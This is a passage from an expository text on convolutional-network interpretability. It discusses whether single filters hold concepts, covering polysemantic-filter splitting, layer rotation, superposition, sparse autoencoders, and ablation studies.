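(VGG-M and VGG-S are smaller relatives of VGG-16.) The new networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the loss may not explain the whole gain. Smaller deliberate changes to an image were usually enough to make the new networks give a wrong answer.

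Individual filters became more informative. When Zhang and colleagues used only one filter's highest activation to tell birds from random images, the average accuracy for VGG-16 rose from 72.1% to 82.4%. That is still well below the accuracy of the whole network, so even these filters do not fully encode "bird". The specialised filters also did not match parts one to one. In a network trained on horses, people labelled 75% of them "torso".

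The loss also assumes an answer to the question about filter 66. Zhang and colleagues assume that two categories do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes count as different. The loss would therefore penalise a filter that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows for two of those three responses, even if "torso of a grazing animal" were a good concept.

These results show that a network can classify images well when its filters are more specialised. But ordinary training produced less specialised filters, so the results are not evidence that a filter in an ordinary VGG-16 holds only one concept.

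### Splitting a filter by its inputs

More recent methods split a filter in an existing network. The assumption is that when a filter responds to two unrelated concepts, different filters in the layer below cause each response. *PURE* (2024) takes the images that activate a unit most strongly, calculates how much each unit in a lower layer contributes to that activation, and groups images with similar contributions. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and this procedure separated the two. The resulting units are called "virtual" because the network does not change.

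Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the same assumption to decide whether a filter has one concept or several. They look for filters that are important for at least two classes. For each class, they calculate the average contribution of every filter in the layer below, then compare the two lists of contributions. If the cosine similarity between the lists is below 0.5, they classify the filter as polysemantic.

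Channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 is important for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its similarity for the two classes is 0.47, so it only just counts as polysemantic, even though clocks and cauliflowers seem unrelated.

The same test could help with filter 66. If sheep, horses and cows activate it through the same lower filters, we have good reason to say it detects one thing. If they activate it through different lower filters, the result would be harder to interpret. A filter that responds to a dog from any angle may depend on one set of lower filters for the front view and another for the side view, much like the viewpoint-independent units that Cheon and colleagues found in untrained networks. We could then count two concepts when there is only one.

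To split a polysemantic filter, Hesse and colleagues make two copies of it, one for each concept. They remove from each copy the inputs that mainly contribute to the other concept. Inputs that belong to neither concept in particular remain in both copies and are counted twice, so they subtract a third copy that contains only these shared inputs.

Suppose the clock inputs contribute 3 to the original filter, the cauliflower inputs 4 and the shared inputs 2, for a total of 9. The first copy gives 3 + 2 = 5, the second gives 4 + 2 = 6 and the third gives 2. Since 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, the rest of the network receives the same number as before.

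Hesse and colleagues tested this on new images for all the polysemantic filters they found in that layer. On images of its own class, a new filter's average activation was 114% or 125% of the original filter's. On images of the other class, it was between −9% and −21%. The separation is clean, but the method needs class labels and separates only two concepts at a time. They expect it to work better in later layers, where filters are more closely related to classes.

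*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. Its method needs no labels and determines the number of concepts from the data. It collects the positions where a unit's activation is strongest, calculates how much every input contributes at each position, and groups similar contributions. Each group becomes a new subunit. If an input is clearly more important for one subunit than for the rest, that subunit gets the input's whole weight. If no subunit or small set of subunits clearly stands out, all of them share the weight equally. In the clock and cauliflower example, the two subunits would give 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 1 = 5, which again add up to 9 without a third copy.

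Bağcı and colleagues applied the method to several networks, including DINOv2, and report that the subunits are about as coherent as those from the best competing methods, or more so. Sparse autoencoders, one of the main alternatives, only approximate the original activations.

An exact sum does not prove that the subunits are real concepts, because splitting a filter's weights at random into two sets would also give results that add up to the original activation. The evidence for separate concepts is that the subunits respond to different things. For DUNE, this evidence depends on how many of the strongest activations the researcher includes and on the images in the probe dataset, which must include cauliflowers for the method to find a cauliflower subunit.

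## Whether knowledge sits in filters or in combinations of them

The fourth condition of a memory claim is that the knowledge sits in the named filter, not only in a combination of filters. Net2Vec's learned combinations did at least as well as the best single filter for most concepts, which casts doubt on many claims about single filters. But filters might still be special in some way even if combinations do better. To find out, we first have to distinguish the things in a network that could hold the knowledge.

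### Four candidates

Someone who says that a filter remembers dog heads could mean that the knowledge is in the filter's weights, in the feature map it produces, in a direction across all the channels of its layer, or in all the layers up to that point.

A thought experiment rules out the weights on their own. Swapping two channels was enough to turn a filter for vertical edges into one for horizontal edges, and a shuffle can do the same to a filter for dog heads. Suppose the filter reads three channels that respond to eyes, noses and wheels, and has weights of 1, 1 and −2. After the shuffle, the same weights multiply wheels, eyes and noses, in that order:

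| Image | Eyes | Noses | Wheels | Output before the shuffle | Output after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 + 2 − 0 = 5 | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 − 6 = −6, which the ReLU turns into 0 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |

The filter now responds to cars instead of dog heads, although none of its own weights changed. Putting the weights in the new order, −2, 1 and 1, restores the original response, even though the list of weights now differs from the one the filter started with. The weights are necessary, but they hold knowledge only in relation to the channels they are applied to.

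Crediting the whole stack of layers is never wrong, because the stack includes everything the response depends on, but it is not very informative. All the filters in a layer share the layers beneath them, so crediting the stack doesn't distinguish the dog filter from the snow filter next to it.

That leaves the filter's response and a direction. A direction is a list of weights, one for each filter in the layer, and its response at one position is

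s = Σ vₖ · aₖ

where aₖ is the activation of filter k and vₖ is its weight. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions aren't something researchers impose on the network from outside. At each position in its window, a filter in the next layer multiplies all the channels by weights and adds the results, so it reads the layer along directions. Nothing in this arithmetic requires a concept to have a channel of its own.

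### Random directions that look like concepts

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an early argument against locating knowledge in single units in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose the weights vₖ at random and looked at the images with the highest s, just as other researchers had looked at the images that most activated a single unit.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions, which are weighted combinations of units. They used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, with images that the networks had not trained on. In the digit network, one unit seemed to respond to a round stroke in the lower part of a digit, and a random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs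 for a random direction also appeared to belong together. They concluded that the information about meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, rather than in the individual units.

If an arbitrary mixture of filters can be named as easily as a single filter, we learn very little from naming a single filter.

The evidence is weak, though. Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by looking at a few top images, without independent raters or a score, and did not count how many random directions gave an incoherent set. Digits also make the test easy, because most of the sets they show contain only one or two different digits, and any group of handwritten 2s will share some strokes. Photographs may have a similar problem, because images with similar activations often look alike, and the images at the far end of any direction may all have similar activations. Szegedy and colleagues note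 that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested these two views experimentally. If nameable concepts lie along most directions, replacing a layer's filters with random directions should leave about as many nameable channels as before. If training has lined up the concepts with individual filters, the number should fall.

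Their replacement was a random rotation, and two filters are enough to show how it works. Suppose one responds to lamps and the other to beds, with activations a₁ and a₂. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new channels:

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2

r₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

A lamp that gave activations of 4 and 0 now gives about 2.83 and −2.83. A bed that gave 0 and 4 now gives about 2.83 and 2.83. The first new channel responds equally to lamps and beds, so neither "lamp filter" nor "bed filter" describes it. But the layer has lost no information, because (r₁ − r₂) / √2 recovers the lamp filter's activation and (r₁ + r₂) / √2 the bed filter's.

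Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes and rotated the activations of all 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. At every position, they multiplied the list of 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 new channels and counted how many different concepts at least one channel matched. The count was 80% lower than for the original filters. With partial rotations, the count decreased as the rotation got larger.

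The rotation need not change any of the network's outputs, because the later layers, g, can compute g(Qᵀr) instead of g(a), where Qᵀ is the matrix that reverses the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to work with rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene-trained AlexNet, reset its last three layers and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

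This is good evidence against the idea that any direction is as meaningful as a filter. It also explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have got a different impression. For most of the concepts that Zhou and colleagues illustrate, the best single filter was better than the best rotated channel both by eye and by IoU. For heads, however, the rotated channel's top images looked highly consistent, and anyone who looked only at those images would have missed that the channel was a worse match by IoU over the whole dataset.

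However, a random direction is a weak baseline. After a random rotation, each new channel mixes all 256 filters, typically with weights of about 1/16, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If a concept depends on eight particular filters, such a mixture will almost never single them out. Net2Vec's combinations are also directions, but Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for each concept from labelled images. Filters can be better than random directions and worse than learned ones, so the two experiments don't conflict.

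The 80% figure also depends on how Network Dissection counts. A channel drops out of the count once its IoU falls below the cut-off, so the average overlap may have fallen by much less than 80%. A rotated channel might also respond to something coherent that Broden doesn't label, which would still support the original claim by Szegedy and colleagues.

The accuracy results show that a network can classify scenes well without nameable filters. Different networks can compute the same function, which matters when explaining their outputs. Rotating the layer and adjusting the later layers to match would preserve the network's information about lamps, but looking for a lamp filter would be pointless.

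### Why training might favour single filters

Bau and colleagues found that concepts line up with filters, but their experiment doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have values of 3 and −3. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the channels clockwise by 45 degrees, the values become 0 and about −4.24, and the ReLU turns both into 0. A rotation before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and later layers can't undo the change. Because the ReLU treats the channel directions differently from all others, it matters what the network learns to put on each channel.

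The details of training also seem to matter. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary AlexNet's (50.5% against 50.0%), but Network Dissection matched far fewer concepts to its filters. Their untested intuition is that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. If they are right, how much knowledge sits in single filters depends partly on whether the network uses batch normalisation, which people choose for other reasons.

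### More concepts than filters

A rotated layer can hold at most as many independent directions as it has filters. A layer may need to represent more concepts than that, and superposition is a hypothesis about how it could. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving the features directions that are not at right angles to one another. (A "feature" here is anything the network represents separately, whether or not it has a name.)

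The smallest example puts three features into two channels. For now, let the channels take negative values. The three directions point 120 degrees away from each other:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two channel values with the feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the channels hold (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5s are interference, because features 2 and 3 are inactive. A ReLU sets these negative values to 0, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

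This becomes unreliable when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 both have a strength of 1, the channels hold (0.5, 0.866) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The next layer receives the right features, but at half their strength. If feature 1 has a strength of 3 and feature 2 a strength of 1, the readings are 2.5, 0 and 0, so feature 2 is lost. If all three features are equally strong, the channels hold (0, 0) and all three readings are 0. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. Most concepts in photographs are like this, since each one, such as a dog or a lamp, is absent from most photographs.

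The same arrangement can produce polysemantic filters. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives (0.5, 0.866), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.866). The dot products are still −0.5 and the next layer can still read each feature, but the first channel now gives 0.5 for both feature 1 and feature 3. If those features are clocks and cauliflowers, a researcher who looks only at this channel will see it respond to both, much like the ResNet-50 channel that Hesse and colleagues split. The layer still separates clocks from cauliflowers, but neither channel represents cauliflowers alone.

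In a real convolutional network, activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so features can't be arranged at 120 degrees in exactly this way. Interference between two sets of non-negative activations is positive or zero, and the next layer would need negative weights or a negative bias to remove it. Real layers also have hundreds of channels instead of two, so many directions can be almost at right angles to each other, which keeps the interference between any two small.

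### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

Fong and Vedaldi needed labelled images to find a concept's direction. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from the layer's activations alone. In the usual form, which Chiaburu and colleagues set out, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here a is the list of the layer's activations, and z is a longer list of how active each feature is. The matrix W and the biases b and c turn activations into features. The matrix D is the dictionary, which has one direction for each feature and turns the features back into â, an approximation of a. Training adjusts W, b, c and D to make â close to a while keeping most of z at zero. Some versions limit how many features can be active at once. The autoencoders that Colin and colleagues trained on vision transformers had up to 7,680 features,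 of which only 38 could be active at a time.

The triangle example can be written as a small sparse autoencoder. If W and D both contain the three directions and the biases are zero, the activations (1, 0) become the features (1, 0, 0), which D turns back into (1, 0). With features 1 and 2 both active, the activations (0.5, 0.866) become (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features active, but D returns only (0.25, 0.433), half the original activations.

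To use an autoencoder on a convolutional network, researchers can treat each position in the feature maps as a separate example. If a layer has 512 channels, each position gives the autoencoder a list of 512 numbers. Each feature it finds therefore has a map of where it is active, as a filter does. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applied this method to a network trained on more than 100,000 images of nerve cells, grown from healthy people and from people with inherited Parkinson's disease. The study used a convolutional network rather than a transformer because convolutional networks keep track of where things are.

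Some of the most direct evidence that individual filters don't show everything a layer has learned comes from InceptionV1. Researchers had already closely studied its curve detectors, early-layer neurons that respond to curves, but the known family had gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps. Someone who examined the layers one neuron at a time would have concluded that these detectors were absent, although the information was present in combinations of neurons.

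*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work on the same network and reports examples of "cross layer superposition", in which examining a single layer may not be enough to find what the network has learned. It says that understanding the whole network will require automated methods.

### Single filters against dictionary elements

A few striking features don't show that dictionaries are better in general. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested the general claim with 481 participants, 392 of whom completed the experiments successfully. Participants had to choose which of two new images strongly activates a unit, a task taken from Borowski and colleagues.

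The study compared 80 units from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16 with matching directions. For each unit, it took the 300 images that activate the unit most strongly, recorded the activations of the unit's whole layer, and learned a dictionary of ten elements from them. The matching direction was the element that was the most active one in the largest number of those images. The dictionary was learned with non-negative matrix factorisation, not a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a table of activations A by a product of two smaller tables, ZDᵀ, in which no number can be negative. D holds the dictionary elements, and Z records how much of each element an image contains.

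People can sometimes solve this task by elimination, for instance by choosing the image without a monkey when all the weakly activating ones show monkeys. In their second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore took both sets of images from the same or related categories. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Experiment | Single units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
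| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary elements did better in every comparison, by four to nine points. Their accuracy rose with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. The correlations for single units were weaker and not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The dictionary elements' advantage in deep layers matters because that is where people most often claim that a filter remembers an object.

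Single units did fairly well too, with people answering correctly about three times out of four. But the real baseline for the original task may be nearer 60%, the accuracy people reached without informative images in the 2026 control by Colin and colleagues. Matching the categories should reduce this problem, but after looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly worked.

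The comparison is also narrower than a general test of filters against directions, because each dictionary element came from images that a particular unit already responded to. The element may often be a cleaner version of what that unit detects. This design makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how many concepts the single units miss. Colin and colleagues say that future studies should test dictionaries learned from a layer's activations in general.

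They also measured how widely the dictionary elements are spread across a layer. For an element d in a layer with p units, the score is

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 0 if every unit has the same weight. The average was 0.45 for VGG-16 and 0.40 for ResNet-50. In a layer of 512 units, an element spread evenly over about 166 of them would score 0.45, and one spread over about 195 would score 0.40. These elements are a long way from being single filters.

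The score can detect a mismatch between features and filters, but it can't show whether a layer has more features than filters. For example, rotating a layer with exactly one feature per filter would spread the features over many filters without adding any. Colin and colleagues therefore go further than the measurement allows when they take ResNet-50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. Batch normalisation is another possible cause, because ResNet-50 uses it and the original VGG-16 does not, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

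People did about equally well on the two networks with single units, but 3.6 points better on ResNet-50 with dictionary elements. Zimmermann and colleagues found that newer networks are no easier to interpret, but they mostly tested single channels, so their finding may partly reflect how well each network's concepts line up with its channels.

### Problems with learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, so a feature it finds could come partly from the autoencoder. One way to check is to retrain it from a different random start. A feature that belongs to the network under study should appear again, since the network hasn't changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability between such runs as a known failure of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and dead features, which never become active.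 *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that two autoencoders can behave alike without having learned the same features. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Activations alone may not settle whether knowledge sits in filters or in combinations of them. Suppose a layer gives (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for grass and (1, 1) for a dog on grass. A dictionary with the two features "dog" and "grass" reproduces all three exactly, with both features active for the dog on grass. Adding a third feature, "dog on grass", also allows exact reproduction, with only one active feature per image. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the second dictionary. But that dictionary's "dog" feature is inactive for dogs on grass, which makes it a worse dog detector than the layer's first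 channel. Barez and colleagues list problems of this kind as feature splitting and feature absorption.

The method also assumes that the layer's activations are a sum of separate features, each with one direction. Some researchers cited by Chiaburu and colleagues argue that certain concepts need several dimensions. Curve orientation may be one, since it varies continuously around a circle. The number of curve detectors in a layer would then depend partly on how finely the dictionary divides the circle, and some of Gorton's missing detectors may be slices of one continuous feature. Later layers might also be able to detect "dog", "animal" and "furry" along three directions even if the activations aren't a sum of three separate parts.

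A sparse autoencoder trained on a convolutional network's activations can learn directions with negative weights that point to activations a ReLU could never produce. Colin and colleagues used non-negative factorisation instead, partly for this reason and partly because they consider it more stable.

Researchers also lack a reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that people may not understand a dictionary's features even if it has many of them, their directions are nearly perpendicular and few are active at a time. They tested this on autoencoders for three vision transformers. They gave a language model captions of small patches from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activations, and had it generate an explanation of the feature. They then had a language model use the explanation to predict the feature's activation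 on patches from ten other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

This score did not correlate with the standard measures of dictionary quality, and those measures did not correlate with each other. The first result could be partly due to the new score. Half of the ten test images were chosen because they strongly activate the feature, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation becomes an unreliable way to evaluate names on samples chosen this way. But the standard measures can't all be tracking interpretability if they don't correlate with each other.

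A dictionary feature still needs a name, and naming it can go wrong in the same ways as naming a filter. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that if researchers collect every image that activates a sparse-autoencoder feature above some threshold, most will be only just above it. A small change in the threshold can then change many of the examples and suggest a different meaning.

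A single filter may be a worse detector than the best direction, but it is part of the network itself. Two researchers who disagree about filter 66 can therefore be certain that they are examining the same filter, whereas with a dictionary feature they would first have to check that their dictionaries contain the same one.

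## Whether the network uses what a filter detects

The fifth condition of a memory claim is that the network uses what the filter detects. To test this, researchers have to change the filter's output and see whether the network's final output changes. Recording the filter's activations isn't enough, because they only show what the filter responds to.

### Information and representation

Philosophers distinguish between carrying information about something and representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, although nothing in the tree counts them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives this as an example of natural information, which requires only a lawful connection between two things. Under a distinction the paper takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a representation also has to play a role in a system's processing because of its content.

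Even an untrained network can meet the weaker standard. Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in an untrained network, and these units carried information about faces, though the later layers did not use it.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in this sense is always true, while a representation may be false. A rock can carry information just as a thermometer does, but the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature, so unlike the rock, it can be wrong if it is faulty. People who say that a filter remembers snow usually mean that it represents snow, much as a thermometer represents temperature.

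### Three criteria and what they mean for a filter

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, and a test for each. Harding wrote about language models, but the criteria suit any network in which later layers use the activations of earlier ones.

The first criterion is that the activations carry information about the property. Researchers can check this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and testing it on new inputs. For a single filter, a threshold on its highest activation can be enough, as it was for the airplane filter in VGG-16.

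The second is use, which is tested by changing the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leaving the other information alone, and checking whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding's example is a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the model should become unsure whether to choose "is" or "are". If it switched to "was", the output might be worse, but this wouldn't show that the model used the information about number. Likewise, removing a snow filter should make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts but not bedrooms.

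The third is misrepresentation, meaning that the activations can get the property wrong. To test for it, we take an input that the network gets wrong, correct the activations and see whether the output improves. Suppose a photograph of a white beach activates the snow filter, and the network answers "ski resort". We lower the filter's activations to what they would be without snow. If the answer changes to "beach", the filter had misrepresented sand as snow.

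Bau and colleagues produced errors of this kind on purpose. They changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then classified it as a bedroom. Filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while filters for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph contained no such things. The evidence of misrepresentation would be even stronger if restoring those filters' original activations also restored the right answer, which is the test Harding describes.

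But deciding that a filter is wrong requires knowing what it is supposed to detect. Someone could reply that the filter in the beach example correctly detected bright white ground, and that the later layers mistook white ground for snow. Lowering the filter's activations would change the answer to "beach" in either case. Harding accepts that if nobody can change two properties separately, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This defense of the filter has a limit, because if we widen its name to include everything that activates it, the filter can never be wrong, so it fails the third criterion.

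*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. A snow filter might count as representing snow while the network classifies scenes, but not after someone retrains the last layer to count people, even if the filter's responses stay the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more sympathetic to the criterion. It describes a small network in which one part treats two different inputs as the same, and suggests that this misrepresentation may help explain the network's wrong answer.

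For the fifth condition, the use criterion matters most, and researchers usually test it by ablation.

### Ways of switching a filter off

Ablation means switching a filter off, or replacing its output with a constant, to see what the network loses. Zero ablation, the simplest version, sets the filter's whole feature map to zero for every image. Mean ablation uses the filter's average activation instead. Optimal ablation, a newer variant, uses the constant that least harms the network's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that zero ablation can cause disruptions that would never occur naturally.

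Suppose a filter outputs 5 for every image. A filter in the next layer adds this 5 to its evidence for a dog, and has a bias of −5 that cancels it. If the evidence for a dog is 3, the second filter outputs 5 + 3 − 5 = 3. Zero ablation of the first filter changes this to 0 + 3 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network stops detecting the dog. But the first filter carries no information about the image, since its output never changes. Mean ablation would replace its output with its average, which is also 5, so the second filter would still output 3.

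Replacing a filter's output with its average (mean ablation) can do more damage than replacing it with zero (zero ablation). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. One possible reason is that a selective filter outputs zero for most images. If a filter outputs 10 for ten images out of a hundred and 0 for the rest, its average is 1. Mean ablation then changes its output for all hundred images, to a value the filter never produces, while zero ablation changes it for only ten.

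*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes activation patching, in which researchers save the activations from one input and insert them while the network processes another, rather than inserting a constant. For example, they could give the snow filter the feature map it produced for a bedroom while the other filters process a ski resort. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such replacements because they keep activations within the model's natural range. Each filter's values are then realistic, but the combination may not be, since few photographs produce both the snow filter's response to a bedroom and the other filters' responses to a ski resort's mountains.

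Where the program makes the change also matters. Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero has the same effect as zero ablation if only a ReLU follows. If batch normalisation comes before the ReLU, it may shift the filter's output from zero to a constant that nobody chose. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a similar error in language models, where a natural way of writing the code switches off a mixture of several components instead of the intended one.

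### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues used zero ablation on the VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They switched off each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy fell at telling each class from all the others. This accuracy gives equal weight to the class and to everything else, so guessing scores 50%.

The four filters whose removal did the most damage to "ski resort" were the ones that Network Dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy for this class from 81.4% to 64.0%. That is more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, from less than 1% of the layer's filters. Bau and colleagues then removed the 20 most important filters, and in a separate test removed the other 492:

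| Filters left in the layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 filters, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy fell only slightly. With only those 20, its accuracy on ski resorts fell by 3.7 points and it could recognise little else. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in other classes. Removing the 20 most important filters for each class in turn reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by just 3.6 points.

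The filters were ranked on training images, and the damage was measured on new ones. Using new images matters because when 512 filters are tested on a small set of images, a few will seem important by luck.

The experiment is good evidence that the network uses these filters, and in the expected way, since one would look for snow and mountains in a ski resort. It doesn't show that any filter stands for ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that the filters that best matched a concept were important to many classes, while those important to one class or none matched concepts less well. The table also suggests that classes share filters. An average loss of 0.7 points over 365 classes totals about 256 points, of which "ski resort" can account for at most 100. More than half of the net loss must therefore fall on other classes, although it averages less than one point per class.

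### Are selective filters important?

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They measured each filter's selectivity for classes with the same formula as UnitMem, (m − r) / (m + r), but here m is the filter's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all the others. A filter that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. They also set each filter's output to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

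In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective filters tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. The early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units might even harm performance.

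Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy for "youth hostel" by 23 points and for "bedroom" by 15. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points, and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring".

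The small overall loss includes the large losses for single classes. The test set had 200 images for each of 365 classes, or 73,000 in total, so the overall loss of 0.2% is about 146 images. A fall of 23 points for youth hostels is 46 images, and a fall of 15 points for bedrooms is 30. Together, these two classes make up about half of the overall loss.

Averaging accuracy over all classes also makes unselective filters seem more important than selective ones. In a network with 100 classes, removing one filter might lower accuracy by 20 points on a single class, while removing another lowers it by 1 point on every class. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points and 1 point respectively, so the second filter would seem five times as important, although one class depends heavily on the first. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet. Removing a more selective filter reduced overall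 accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

When Zhou and colleagues removed single filters from this network, overall accuracy never fell by more than 1%. For more than half of the filters in Conv5, however, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the worst-affected one will usually lose accuracy even if the filter is unimportant, so they also removed random directions, obtained by rotating the layer at random as in the rotation experiments on nameable concepts. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing filters did. The classes most damaged by removing a filter also matched the pictures that activated it, which chance would not explain.

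The two papers also differ in their use of batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues mostly used networks with it, and found that it makes filters less selective. Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet and found that single filters then carried less information about particular classes.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a filter detects a concept. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cats, deer, dogs and horses. A perfect fur detector might average 4 for each of these four classes and 0 for the other six. Class selectivity compares the highest class average, 4, with the average over the other nine classes, 12 / 9 = 1.33, so the detector's selectivity is only (4 − 1.33) / (4 + 1.33) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as fur, and that their results may not apply to it.

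Relying on single filters doesn't show that a network works well either. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on data in which different shares of the labels were assigned at random, so the networks could only memorise those labels. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as more filters were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when filters were removed than the five that did worst.

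### Does removing named filters cost too little?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which also questions Network Dissection's low cut-off, Freiesleben is not convinced by the reply. He says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. These conditions are close to Harding's first two criteria.

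Freiesleben argues that single filters fail on both counts. He points out that only a small share of ResNet filters match a concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any filter. Removing a filter has little effect overall. He puts the loss for a class at around 8% on average, with 50% in one extreme case. He predicts that removing all 37 of the ResNet's "airplane" filters would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

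Nobody tested this prediction, and it doesn't follow from the small effect of removing single filters, because thirty-seven filters that detect the same thing can compensate for one another until all of them are gone. Experiments that removed several filters together suggest that the loss could be large. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues removed filters one after another, always choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy for that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random filters made almost no difference. In VGG-16, removing 20 filters brought average class accuracy close to chance.

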